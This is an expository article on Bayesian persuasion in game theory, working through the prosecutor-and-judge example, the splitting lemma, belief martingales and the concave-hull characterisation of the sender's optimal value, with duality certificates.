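# Bayesian persuasion: moving beliefs and the concave hull of the value function

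## What does it mean to move a rational opponent's beliefs?

Bayesian persuasion is the branch of game theory that studies how one party can influence another's decisions purely by controlling what the other learns. The other party is fully rational, understands where the information comes from, and knows what the first party wants. The name comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's article *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), but Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed much of the mathematics in the 1960s for a different problem, in which one player knows a secret and every move that uses the secret reveals some of it. A later survey, Kamenica's *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (2019), contrasts persuasion with incentives, such as payments or threats, and with making an action easier to carry out. Persuasion changes only beliefs, not the payoffs or the available actions.

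### A prosecutor, a judge and a hundred defendants

Kamenica and Gentzkow open with a courtroom example in which a defendant is either guilty or innocent. Game theorists call an unknown fact that affects payoffs, such as the defendant's guilt, the state. Before seeing any evidence, the prosecutor and the judge both believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. This shared starting belief is the prior. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

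Neither the judge nor the prosecutor knows the state, so each compares actions by expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If the judge believes the defendant is guilty with probability p, her expected payoff is p from convicting and 1 − p from acquitting. She therefore convicts when p is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts, as the prosecutor would like, but this assumption has very little effect on the results.

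The prosecutor (the sender, in the general theory) chooses the investigation, such as whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask an expert witness. The law then obliges him to report the full outcome to the judge (the receiver), and he cannot bribe her or lie to her. In the formal model, an investigation is a signal, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. The message is what the judge sees.

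Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge assigns each defendant a 0.3 probability of guilt and acquits them all. With a perfect investigation, she convicts only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions by designing a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the remaining 40. Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60.

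No investigation can produce more than 60 convictions. The judge convicts a group only if at least half of its members are guilty, so at least half of everyone she convicts is guilty, and only 30 people are guilty. If the optimal test flagged a 31st innocent person, the guilty share of those flagged would drop to 30 in 61, just under half, and the judge would acquit everyone.

Most tests do less well for the prosecutor. A teaching note that borrows the article's title, *Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), tries one that flags 80% of the guilty and 30% of the innocent. Here is how it compares with the others, per 100 defendants:

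| Investigation | Guilty flagged | Innocent flagged | Belief in guilt after a flag | Convictions | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 100 |
| Teaching note's test | 24 | 21 | 0.53 | 45 | 73 |
| Prosecutor's best | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | 60 | 70 |

The belief after a message is the posterior. Counting heads works well enough here, but the general recipe for a posterior is Bayes' rule:

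posterior of guilt = (probability of the message if guilty × prior of guilt) ÷ (overall probability of the message)

The prosecutor's best investigation always flags a guilty defendant and flags an innocent one with probability 3/7. The posterior probability of guilt after a flag is therefore (1 × 0.3) ÷ (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. After a clearance it is 0, because the investigation never clears a guilty defendant.

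### Why the judge is not fooled

The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants. She also knows that the prosecutor chose the investigation to get this result, but that is no reason for her to discount the flag.

The prosecutor's motive explains why he chose this test, but once the judge knows the test, his motive doesn't affect how strongly a flag points to guilt, so she has no reason to discount it. If she acquitted the flagged defendants out of suspicion of the prosecutor, she would be right about 30 of them and wrong about 30, which is no better than convicting them all. Her beliefs are, in Kamenica's phrase, well calibrated. Of all the defendants to whom she assigns a one-half probability of guilt, half are guilty.

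Her beliefs are also right on average. She holds belief 0.5 about 60 defendants and belief 0 about the other 40, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the prior. No signal can shift that average, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only limit Bayes' rule puts on the prosecutor. He controls how her beliefs spread around the average. Spread is useful to him because her verdict changes only when her belief reaches 0.5. Lowering her belief from 0.3 to 0 doesn't lose him a conviction, since she was going to acquit anyway, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 wins him one.

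The last column of the table shows who gains from the investigation. The judge reaches 70 just verdicts with no evidence and 70 under the prosecutor's best investigation, so she gains nothing. She can't be made worse off either, because a rational receiver can always ignore the message. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that if persuasion systematically harms its targets in the real world, limited rationality is probably at work. The investigation does change the kind of mistake the judge makes. She frees 30 guilty people without evidence and convicts 30 innocent people with the investigation.

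The judge in the example does not mind this, because she counts the two errors as equally bad. Robertson, who studies the same courtroom with a loss-averse judge, objects that wrongful convictions seem to matter more in reality. The threshold of 0.5 comes entirely from the equal weighting. If the judge minded a wrongful conviction nine times as much as a wrongful acquittal, she would convict only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9, and the prosecutor could get just 3 innocent defendants convicted along with the 30 guilty. He would still win more convictions than with full evidence, in line with Robertson's finding that persuasion helps the prosecutor even against an extremely loss-averse judge, provided he does not underestimate her aversion. If he used the test designed for a threshold of 0.5, this stricter judge would convict no one.

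### In what sense it is manipulation

Kamenica's survey lists "manipulation of beliefs" as a keyword. The term needs some defending, since the beliefs are calibrated, correct on average, and held by someone who knows exactly what the persuader is doing.

One defence looks at individual cases instead of the average. Relative to the prior, the prosecutor's investigation moves the judge toward the truth about 70 defendants: the 30 guilty, for whom her belief in guilt rises, and the 40 innocent people whom the test clears. It moves her away from the truth about the 30 innocent people whom it flags. Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020) defines deception by a similar comparison, but the benchmark is what another message would have done, not the prior. Roughly, a message is deceptive in a given state if the sender could have sent another that would have left the receiver with beliefs closer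 to the truth. In one of Sobel's examples, as in the courtroom, the sender always sends a certain message in the first state and sometimes sends it in the second. Sending it in the second state counts as deceptive even though the receiver is rational and knows the sender's strategy. Such a receiver is not deceived "on average", as Sobel puts it, but in particular cases the message leads to a worse decision.

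Sobel's model does not fit the courtroom perfectly, because Sobel's sender sees the state and then picks the message, whereas the prosecutor picks only the rule and does not control which innocent people the test will flag. Deception can also be defined differently. Sobel notes that if it means inducing irrational beliefs, it cannot happen in equilibrium, where each player is doing the best they can given what the other does and the receiver's beliefs match the sender's actual behavior.

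A prosecutor cannot bias a rational judge, but he can choose what she will be unsure about. He could have told her everything, but he has arranged for her to stay ignorant in exactly the cases where her ignorance helps him.

### Two settings and their order of moves

In the first setting the sender designs a signal. Kamenica gives the sequence:

1. The sender chooses a signal.
2. The receiver observes which signal the sender chose.
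3. Chance draws the state according to the prior.
4. Chance draws a message, using the probabilities that the signal assigns in that state.
5. The receiver sees the message and updates by Bayes' rule.
6. The receiver acts.

The sender chooses a signal first and cannot later replace it or misreport its message, even if he dislikes the result. This ability to bind himself is called commitment, and real senders may or may not have it. Commitment matters more than whether the sender starts out ignorant. Kamenica points out that a school can know each student's ability and still fit the model, as long as it makes its grading policy public and applies it to a large population of students.

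A pattern of police patrols can be a signal, just as a test or a report can. Kamenica retells a model by the economist Edward Lazear in which the police are the sender, a driver is the receiver, and the state is whether an officer is watching a given mile of road. With the numbers from the courtroom example, there are 100 miles, 30 officers, and a driver who slows down wherever the chance of an officer is at least one half. If the police scatter at random over the whole road, the driver speeds everywhere. If they always patrol the same 30 miles, the driver slows down on those 30. If they rotate unpredictably within a known stretch of 60 miles, the driver slows down on all 60.

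The second setting has no designer. Aumann and Maschler worked on it between 1966 and 1968, partly with Richard Stearns, for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The worry was that American negotiating tactics might tell the Soviet side something about the American arsenal. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, sets out the standard version, which runs as follows:

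1. Chance draws the state according to the prior, and only the informed player learns it.
2. Both players choose actions at the same moment.
3. Both see the two actions, but the uninformed player does not see the payoffs, which could give the state away.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 indefinitely, in the same state, and each cares about the long-run average payoff.

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. One of Renault's examples shows the informed player's difficulty. The two states, a and b, are equally likely. The informed player chooses Top or Bottom, and the opponent chooses Left or Right. The informed player wins 1 if the choices are Top and Left in state a, or Bottom and Right in state b, and nothing otherwise.

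If the game were played only once, the informed player should use what he knows and play Top in state a and Bottom in state b. That earns 1/2 on average whatever the opponent does. In the long game, his first move would reveal the state. From then on the opponent would answer Top with Right and Bottom with Left, and the informed player would win nothing. He does better to ignore what he knows and toss a coin between Top and Bottom at every stage, which is a mixed action, meaning a choice by lottery. This earns 1/4 per stage on average, and Renault shows that he cannot secure more in the long run.

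*Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019) compares the two settings. The designer picks an experiment without knowing the state and can guarantee that it is reliable. The informed player already knows the state and has promised nothing, so his actions can only follow a pattern he is willing to keep to. He also faces an adversary, whereas the designer faces a judge who only wants the right verdict. In both settings, the expected belief after the next message or action equals the current belief.

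They also share a graph, which plots a player's payoff against the belief p. A chord is a straight line between any two points of the graph. A function is concave if no chord rises above its graph, and convex if no chord dips below it. In Renault's example, p is the probability of state a, and the informed player's value when he ignores his secret is u(p) = p(1 − p), which is concave and peaks at 1/4 when p = 1/2. Revealing the state moves the belief to 0 or 1, where u is zero, so his average payoff lies on the chord between those two endpoints, below the graph. Another of Renault's games has u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is convex. There the chord lies above the graph, and the informed player should use his secret openly from the first stage.

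The prosecutor's payoff v(p) is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more, so it is neither concave nor convex. His best investigation produces the beliefs 0 and 0.5, which correspond to the points (0, 0) and (0.5, 1) on the graph of v. At the prior of 0.3, the chord between these points has height 0.6, which is the share of defendants the judge convicts. The concave hull of v, the smallest concave function that is never below v, has the same height at 0.3.

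## Which beliefs can an informed player bring about?

Bayes' rule requires the judge's average posterior belief to equal her prior, and it places no other limit on the prosecutor. Likewise, any informed player can choose any set of posteriors, as long as some weighted average of them equals the prior, and construct a signal that produces them. Game theorists call this result the splitting lemma. Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2023), in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, credit it to 1951 work by David Blackwell as well as to Aumann and Maschler.

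### The splitting lemma

Write p(k) for the prior probability of state k, and x(s | k) for the probability that the signal sends message s in state k. Let w_s be the overall probability of message s, and p_s(k) the posterior probability of state k after that message. The lecture slides by Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, get both directions of the lemma out of one line:

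p(k) × x(s | k) = w_s × p_s(k)

Each side is the probability that the state is k and the message is s. The left side corresponds to drawing the state first and then the message, and the right side to drawing them in the reverse order.

When the line is summed over all messages, the left side becomes p(k), because the message probabilities in each state sum to 1, and the right side becomes the weighted average of the posteriors. The average posterior therefore equals the prior for every signal. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors with this property Bayes plausible.

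To go the other way, start with posteriors p_s and positive weights w_s that sum to 1 and average to the prior. Dividing the line by p(k) gives the signal:

x(s | k) = w_s × p_s(k) ÷ p(k)

These are genuine probabilities, because in state k they sum to the average posterior divided by the prior, which is 1. Message s has overall probability w_s, since adding p(k) × x(s | k) over the states gives w_s times the sum of p_s(k), and that sum is 1. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of p(k) × x(s | k) ÷ w_s, which is p_s(k), as intended. (If p(k) is 0, the formula has no meaning, but the state never occurs and any choice will do.)

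Suppose there are two states, the prior on the first is 0.4, and the sender wants posteriors of 0.1 and 0.8. With only two posteriors, the prior fixes their weights. The higher posterior gets (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ (0.8 − 0.1) = 3/7, and the lower gets 4/7. By the formula, the sender sends the high message with probability (3/7 × 0.8) ÷ 0.4 = 6/7 in the first state and (3/7 × 0.2) ÷ 0.6 = 1/7 in the second, and otherwise sends the low message.

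Bayes' rule confirms it. The high message has overall probability 0.4 × 6/7 + 0.6 × 1/7 = 3/7, and the posterior after it is (0.4 × 6/7) ÷ (3/7) = 0.8. After the low message the posterior is (0.4 × 1/7) ÷ (4/7) = 0.1. In 70 typical cases the numbers come out whole:

| | First state | Second state | Total | Share in first state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High message | 24 | 6 | 30 | 0.8 |
| Low message | 4 | 36 | 40 | 0.1 |
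| All cases | 28 | 42 | 70 | 0.4 |

The courtroom's limit of 60 convictions follows from a general rule. If the prior is p, the sender can produce a belief of q or higher with probability at most p/q. Here the prior is 0.4, so the sender could produce the belief 0.8 at most half the time.

The receiver's expected belief equals the prior of 0.4 only for someone who doesn't know the state. In the first state, the receiver's belief averages 6/7 × 0.8 + 1/7 × 0.1 = 0.7, and in the second it averages 0.2. A sender who has seen the state can therefore expect an informative signal to move the receiver toward the truth. Averaging 0.7 and 0.2 with the states' prior probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, as weights gives 0.4.

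With more states, the lemma has a geometric form. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Forges's slides, *Fifty six years of cheap talk*, show a prior inside a smaller triangle whose corners are the posteriors. The prior must lie in the convex hull of the posteriors, the set of all their weighted averages. This is the only condition unless several receivers get private messages, in which case their beliefs must also be consistent with one another.

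### Actions as messages

The proof also applies when s is a move in a game rather than a statement or a test result, as long as the player chooses the move by a lottery that depends on the state. In another of Renault's two-state examples, the informed player draws the Top row of a payoff table with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b, and otherwise draws the Bottom row. He then plays that row at every stage. Seeing Top at the first stage raises the opponent's probability of state a from 1/2 to 3/4, and seeing Bottom lowers it to 1/4. Later stages only repeat the row, so the belief does not change again.

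With two rows, the informed player can send only two messages per stage. But the player can also use a string of early actions as one message, as Forges explains, and ten stages with two rows give 1,024 strings. When players care only about the long-run average payoff, a finite number of early moves doesn't affect it.

The opponent has to know the lottery to learn from the move. Under the lottery above, Top raises the belief to 3/4. If the informed player planned to play Top only in state a, Top would prove that the state is a. If he planned to play it only in state b, it would prove that the state is b, and if he tossed a fair coin in both states, it would leave the belief at 1/2. The opponent's strategy doesn't affect the calculation, since the opponent has no private knowledge of the state.

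The average belief also stays fixed because the opponent knows the informed player's strategy. Suppose the opponent expects the lottery with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, but the informed player plays Top in both states. The opponent's belief is then 3/4 every time, so the average belief has risen from 1/2 to 3/4. Bayes plausibility is therefore guaranteed only when the receiver understands the signal correctly. In persuasion, the receiver understands it because the sender chooses it in public. In a zero-sum repeated game, theorists look for what the informed player can guarantee against every opposing strategy, including the best reply of an opponent who knows his plan.

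### Beliefs over several rounds

When messages arrive one after another, each posterior is the prior for the next message, so the expected next belief always equals the current one. A random process with this property is called a martingale. If a receiver expected the next message to raise her belief on average, she would already have reason to raise it.

Suppose the sender adds a second round after the high message, splitting the belief of 0.8 into 0.6 and 1 with equal probability. The formula gives the new signal, with 0.8 as the prior. In the first state, the sender sends a conclusive message with probability (1/2 × 1) ÷ 0.8 = 5/8, and in the second state he never sends it. If the receiver sees no conclusive message, her belief falls to (0.8 × 3/8) ÷ (0.8 × 3/8 + 0.2) = 0.6.

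An informed player can bring about any martingale of beliefs that starts at the prior. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) proves this for processes in which the next belief depends only on the current belief and the date, by applying the one-step result period by period. Renault writes that an informed player can "essentially" induce any such martingale. In a game, the number of actions limits how many posteriors the player can split a belief into at a single stage.

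Extra rounds do not make any new distributions of final beliefs possible. The two rounds above end at 0.1, 0.6 or 1, with probabilities 4/7, 3/14 and 3/14. These beliefs average to 0.4, so a single signal with three messages could have produced them. Kamenica uses this to answer the concern that a real prosecutor might order further tests after seeing the first result. The prosecutor can build any such plan into the original investigation. Timing matters only if somebody acts, or cares about the belief, before the final round.

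A martingale confined between 0 and 1 can't keep making large moves forever. Since the expected change in belief is always zero, the expected squared change in each round equals the rise in the expected square of the belief. Over all rounds, these rises add up to the expected square of the last belief minus the square of the prior, p. A number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square, so the expected square of the last belief is at most its expectation, which is p. The expected squared changes therefore sum to at most p − p² = p(1 − p). In the example, this limit is 0.24. The first round accounts for 0.12 and the second for about 0.017, and the rest is the uncertainty that remains.

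Ely and colleagues study a designer, such as a novelist or the organizer of a sport, who must distribute this limited amount of belief movement over time. In their model, a period's suspense increases with the variance of the next belief, but the audience benefits less from each addition to that period's suspense. The designer therefore does best to spread suspense evenly over the periods and fully reveal the outcome only at the end. Under this policy, plot twists become larger and rarer as the story goes on.

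### How many messages are enough?

A sender could use a different message for each strength of evidence, but rarely has reason to. Suppose the receiver in the example has two actions and takes the sender's favorite when her belief is at least 0.5. She takes it whether a message moves her belief to 0.6 or to 1. If the two messages are equally likely and the sender merges them, her belief becomes 0.8 and she takes the same action, so sending them separately gains the sender nothing.

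A sender facing one receiver never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. If an action is best for the receiver at two beliefs, it is also best at any average of the two, because her expected payoff from each action is linear in her belief. So the sender can merge all the messages that lead to a given action into one message that recommends it. The receiver follows the recommendation, so she takes each action with the same probability in each state as before, and neither side's expected payoff changes. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow call a signal straightforward if its messages are recommendations that the receiver follows.

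The number of states also limits how many posteriors the sender needs, which is useful when the receiver has many actions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in d dimensions is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. Beliefs over n states have n − 1 dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others, so n posteriors are enough to average to the prior. But the sender also wants to keep his payoff, and treating it as one more dimension would raise the count to n + 1.

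We can also remove the extra message more directly. In the earlier split into 0.1, 0.6 and 1, the weights were 4/7, 3/14 and 3/14. Since 0.6 is itself an average of 0.1 and 1, the sender can shift weight from 0.6 to the outer beliefs, or the reverse, without changing the overall average. Shifting all the weight off 0.6 leaves 0.1 and 1, with weights 2/3 and 1/3. Shifting weight to 0.6 until none remains on 1 leaves 0.1 and 0.6, with weights 2/5 and 3/5. The sender's payoff changes at a constant rate as he shifts the weights, so it can't fall in both directions, and one of the two-message signals must be at least as good as the original.

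With n states, any n + 1 posteriors allow a shift of this kind, because n + 1 lists of n numbers are always linearly dependent. The sender can therefore keep dropping messages until at most n remain. He can always match the original payoff this way, though he may not be able to reproduce the original spread of beliefs.

Together, the two limits mean that the sender needs no more messages than the smaller of the number of states and the number of actions. In one of Forges's examples, there are two states and the receiver has four actions. At a prior of 1/2, the best signal uses two messages, which lead to beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4. Aybas and Turkel (2019) start from this general limit in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, because a cap on messages can hurt the sender only if it is lower. Constraints on the signal raise the number of messages that may be needed. With n states and K constraints,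 *Constrained Information Design* puts the maximum at n + K posteriors, as one would expect if each constraint is another quantity that the shifts of weight must preserve.

Action recommendations can fail if the receiver doesn't maximize expected payoff. Suppose she values a gamble at its average payoff minus three times its variance. A safe action pays 7, and a risky one pays 10 in the first state and 8 in the second. If she knows the state, she takes the risky action either way. At a belief of 1/2, the risky action has an average payoff of 9 and a variance of 1, so she values it at 6 and takes the safe action. A sender who wants her to take the risky action can get this by telling her the state, but if he merges the two messages into a single recommendation to take the risky action, she will refuse.

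A risk-conscious receiver may need several messages for the same action. *Bayesian Persuasion* does not cover this case, but *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (2022) shows that the number needed for each action is at most one more than the dimension of the set of beliefs at which she takes it. The limit set by the number of states still holds, because the weight-shifting argument does not depend on why the receiver acts. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026) confirms this limit for any attitude to risk. The sender can still send recommendations, but each has to name a belief instead of an action.

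## Why is the best achievable value the concave hull?

The sender wants the Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors that gives him the highest value on average. To compare these distributions, he needs to know how much each belief is worth to him.

Suppose the receiver holds belief p and takes her best action at that belief, a(p). If the sender gets s(a, k) from action a in state k, his expected payoff is

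v(p) = sum over states k of p(k) × s(a(p), k)

The belief p appears twice in the value function, because it determines what the receiver does and also gives the probabilities of the states that the sender's payoff may depend on. The same p works for both because the sender and receiver share a prior, so a message that gives the receiver a posterior of p gives the sender the same posterior. The prosecutor's payoff doesn't depend on the state, so the belief affects it only through the verdict.

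As long as the receiver's action stays the same, v is linear in p. With two states and finitely many actions, the graph of v therefore consists of straight pieces, sometimes with a jump where she switches actions.

### From signals to averages

A signal that leads to posteriors p_s with probabilities w_s earns the sender the average of v over those posteriors. By the splitting lemma, he can have any posteriors and weights that average to the prior. His problem is therefore to

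maximize the sum of w_s × v(p_s), subject to the sum of w_s × p_s being equal to the prior.

This reduction is the first proposition in *Bayesian Persuasion*. The receiver's preferences now matter only through v. The sender can ignore the messages until he has chosen a distribution of posteriors, then recover the signal from it with the formula in the splitting lemma.

### The proof

With two states, each posterior gives a point (p_s, v(p_s)) on the graph of v. If we average these points with weights w_s, the horizontal coordinate is the prior and the vertical coordinate is the sender's expected payoff. Every signal therefore corresponds to a point in the convex hull of the graph, on the vertical line through the prior. Every point of the hull on that line also corresponds to a signal, since it is a weighted average of points on the graph. The sender's best payoff is therefore the height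 of the hull's upper edge at the prior.

That upper edge is cav v, the smallest concave function that is never below v. Two inequalities prove this for any number of states.

No signal earns more than cav v. Let f be any concave function that is never below v. Then

sum of w_s × v(p_s) ≤ sum of w_s × f(p_s) ≤ f(sum of w_s × p_s) = f(prior)

Let f be any concave function that is never below v. The sender's expected payoff is the average of v over the posterior beliefs, which is at most the average of f over them because f is never below v. That average of f is at most the value of f at the prior, because f is concave and the posteriors average to the prior. The concave hull, cav v, is one such f, so the sender's expected payoff cannot exceed the value of cav v at the prior.

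The sender can also reach cav v. Let V(p) be the best payoff he can get, or get arbitrarily close to, when the prior is p. V is never below v, because he can stay silent. V is also concave. Suppose p is an average of two beliefs q and r, with weights λ and 1 − λ. The sender can split p into q and r, then use the best signal for whichever belief results, which earns him λV(q) + (1 − λ)V(r). A single signal can replace these two rounds, so V(p) is at least as large. Since cav v is the smallest concave function that is never below v, V is at least cav v. Together with the upper bound V ≤ cav v, this gives V = cav v.

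The proof doesn't depend on where v comes from, so it also covers the risk-conscious receiver, whose actions don't maximize expected payoff. In a repeated game, the same splitting lets the informed player secure the concave hull of the non-revealing value, but Forges points out that in this setting it is far from obvious that he can't secure more.

### An example with four actions

In Forges's example, the receiver chooses among j1, j2, j3 and j4, and p is the probability of state 1. Each pair below lists the payoff in state 1, then the payoff in state 2.

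| Action | Receiver's payoffs | Sender's payoffs | Receiver's best action when p is | v(p) in that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1 | 0, 5 | 2, 0 | 0 to 1/4 | 2p |
| j2 | 3, 4 | −1, 1 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1 − 2p |
| j3 | 4, 3 | 1, −1 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 2p − 1 |
| j4 | 5, 0 | 0, 2 | 3/4 to 1 | 2(1 − p) |

The receiver expects 5 − 5p from j1, 4 − p from j2, 3 + p from j3 and 5p from j4. Setting neighboring expressions equal gives the cut-offs 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The last column is the sender's expected payoff, which for j2 is −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p.

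The graph of v looks like a letter M. It rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1/2 at p = 1/4, falls to 0 at p = 1/2, rises to 1/2 again at p = 3/4 and falls to 0 at p = 1. The concave hull keeps the two outer slopes and replaces the dip between p = 1/4 and p = 3/4 with a horizontal line at height 1/2.

At a prior of 1/2, the sender gets 0 by revealing nothing, because the belief stays at the bottom of the dip in v. Revealing the state also gives 0, because v is 0 at both ends. The best signal moves the belief to 1/4 or 3/4, the two peaks of v, and gives an expected payoff of 1/2. It sends message H with probability 1/4 in state 1 and 3/4 in state 2, and otherwise sends L. The belief is 1/4 after H and 3/4 after L.

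Suppose the receiver answers H with j1 and L with j4. H is evidence for state 2, and j1 suits state 2, but j1 gives the sender a payoff of 2 only if the state is 1. Similarly, j4 gives him 2 only if the state is 2. He therefore gets 2 in the quarter of cases where the message points to the wrong state and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1/2. If he misled her more often, she would stop responding this way. For example, if H left her with a belief of 0.4, she would take the more cautious j2, which would be worth only 0.2 to him.

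Unlike the judge, this receiver gains from being persuaded. Without a signal she expects 3.5, and with it 3.75.

The sender can use the same two peaks for every prior between them, and only the weights change. At a prior of 0.4, he induces the belief 1/4 with probability 0.7 and the belief 3/4 with probability 0.3. He still earns 1/2, compared with 0.2 from silence. At priors below 1/4 or above 3/4, the hull equals v, so he can do no better than stay silent.

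The concave hull of the prosecutor's value function v rises along the line 2p until it reaches 1 at p = 0.5, then stays flat, so its value at his prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

### Why the receiver must break ties for the sender

At a belief of 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and the prosecutor's best signal relies on her convicting. If she acquits instead, he has to raise her belief to some q above 0.5, which he can do with probability 0.3/q. With q = 0.51 he wins about 58.8% of cases, and with q = 0.501 about 59.9%. He can improve any signal that wins convictions by moving q closer to 0.5, but at 0.5 itself she acquits. The hull is still 0.6 at the prior, but no signal reaches it, so the prosecutor has no best signal.

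Upper semicontinuity rules this out. A function is upper semicontinuous if its value at a point is never below the limit of its values along any sequence approaching that point, so at a jump it takes the higher value. The web appendix to *Bayesian Persuasion* proves that v has this property when the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favor. If an action is best for the receiver at beliefs arbitrarily close to 0.5, it is at least tied for best at 0.5, so she can choose it there.

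With finitely many states and an upper semicontinuous value function, a best signal exists. The sender never needs more messages than there are states, so we can take a sequence of signals of that size whose payoffs approach the best possible. Their posteriors and weights are all numbers between 0 and 1, so some subsequence converges to a limit, which is also a signal. Because the value function is upper semicontinuous, the payoff doesn't drop at the limit. If the judge acquits at 0.5, upper semicontinuity fails, and the payoff drops from nearly 0.6 to 0. *Extended Real-Valued Information Design* (Yoder, 2023) extends the existence result to value functions that equal minus infinity at some beliefs, as happens when producing certainty would be infinitely costly.

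*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) drops the tie-breaking rule and examines what the sender can earn in any equilibrium. In the courtroom the answer is still 0.6, so the rule gives the prosecutor no advantage there. If the judge were going to acquit at 0.5, the prosecutor would have no best signal, so acquitting at 0.5 can't be part of an equilibrium. The paper compares this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. An offer of zero leaves the second player indifferent, but in equilibrium the second player accepts it.

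Ties do matter in their modified version of the courtroom. The prior probability of guilt is 0.25, and a judge who convicts can impose either life in prison or the death penalty, which she considers equally just. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence and 0 from an acquittal, but he considers the death penalty immoral and gets −1 from it. If the judge breaks ties in his favor, he can get a life sentence in half of all cases, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If she breaks them against him, the same investigation leads to the death penalty in half of all cases, for an expected payoff of −0.5, so he does better to produce no evidence and get 0.

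Let w(p) be the sender's payoff when the receiver breaks every tie against him. Lipnowski and colleagues, building on work by Wu, show that his equilibrium payoffs make up the interval from cav w to cav v at the prior. In the modified courtroom, this interval runs from 0 to 0.5. The payoff is 0.25, for example, if the judge sentences three-quarters of those she convicts to life and the rest to death, and would break ties against the prosecutor if he chose any other investigation.

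Suppose there are finitely many states or actions and every state has positive prior probability. The interval then shrinks to a single point if each action is the receiver's only best choice at some belief. The sender no longer needs her to break ties in his favor, because he can shift each posterior slightly toward a belief at which the action he wants is strictly best, and his loss can be as small as he likes. Life imprisonment fails the condition because it is never better for the judge than death. Lipnowski and colleagues show that in finite models, the sender's equilibrium payoff is unique for all receiver payoffs outside a set of measure zero.

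Small preferences can still matter when the prosecutor's value is unique. He would get about 0.5 if the judge slightly preferred life sentences, but 0 if she slightly preferred death sentences. Each value is unique, but an analyst who treated her as indifferent and broke ties in the prosecutor's favor would predict 0.5 in both cases.

### Certifying a signal with a line

The hull also gives a quick way to check that a signal is optimal. A straight line's average height over the posteriors equals its height at the prior, so if the line is never below v, no signal can achieve an average value above that height. A signal that achieves exactly that value is therefore optimal, which happens when the line touches v at every posterior the signal produces.

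For the prosecutor, the line 2p is never below v, touches v at 0 and 0.5, and has height 0.6 at the prior. In Forges's example at a prior of 1/2, the horizontal line at height 1/2 touches both peaks.

With more states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line. It is fixed by one number for each state, its height where the receiver is certain of that state. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024), in *The persuasion duality*, interpret these numbers as prices. They compare the sender to a producer whose raw materials are the states, in the quantities given by the prior. Inducing a posterior amounts to running a production process that uses the states in certain proportions and earns v. A wholesaler offers to buy all the materials at a fixed price for each state. The producer is willing to sell if no process earns more than its materials would fetch:

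v(p) ≤ sum over states k of price(k) × p(k), for every belief p

The wholesaler looks for the prices that meet this condition at the lowest total cost, the sum of price(k) × prior(k). Finding these prices is called the dual problem.

In the courtroom, the line 2p has height 2 where guilt is certain and 0 where innocence is certain. A guilty defendant is therefore worth two convictions and an innocent one is worth none, so the 30 guilty defendants in every 100 are worth 60 convictions. A group that is half guilty is worth one conviction per defendant by this measure, and it yields one. A group that is entirely guilty is worth two per defendant but still yields only one, so a perfect investigation wastes guilty defendants. If the prior rose so that one of the innocent defendants were guilty instead, the prosecutor could win two more convictions.

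The method is more useful when the graph is hard to draw. Suppose that of 100 defendants, 10 are guilty of a serious offense, 20 are guilty of a minor one and 70 are innocent. The judge thinks that acquitting a minor offender is as bad as convicting an innocent person, and that acquitting a serious offender is twice as bad. She convicts a group if twice the number of serious offenders plus the number of minor offenders is at least the number of innocent people. The graph of v is now a surface over a triangle, but three numbers, one for each type of defendant, are enough to solve the problem.

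The prosecutor can get 70 convictions by flagging all 30 guilty defendants and 40 of the innocent ones. To check that he can't do better, we can give each serious offender a weight of 3, each minor offender a weight of 2 and each innocent person a weight of 0. The judge convicts a group only if the number of innocent members is at most the number of minor offenders plus twice the number of serious ones. The size of a convicted group is therefore at most twice the number of minor offenders plus three times the number of serious ones, which is the group's total weight. An acquitted group yields no convictions, so its convictions can't exceed its weight either. All 100 defendants together have a weight of 10 × 3 + 20 × 2 = 70, so no signal can produce more than 70 convictions.

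The value function v equals its concave hull at every belief that an optimal signal can produce. If v were below the hull at one of these beliefs, the sender could split that belief further and earn more. The sender therefore has no reason to order further tests after an optimal signal.

### When the prices exist

A certificate of this kind exists if there are finitely many states and each has positive prior probability. The hull is concave and the prior is then in the interior of its domain, so some plane touches the hull at the prior and is never below it. The heights of that plane at the corners are the prices. Economists say strong duality holds when the best signal and the best prices both exist and give the same total.

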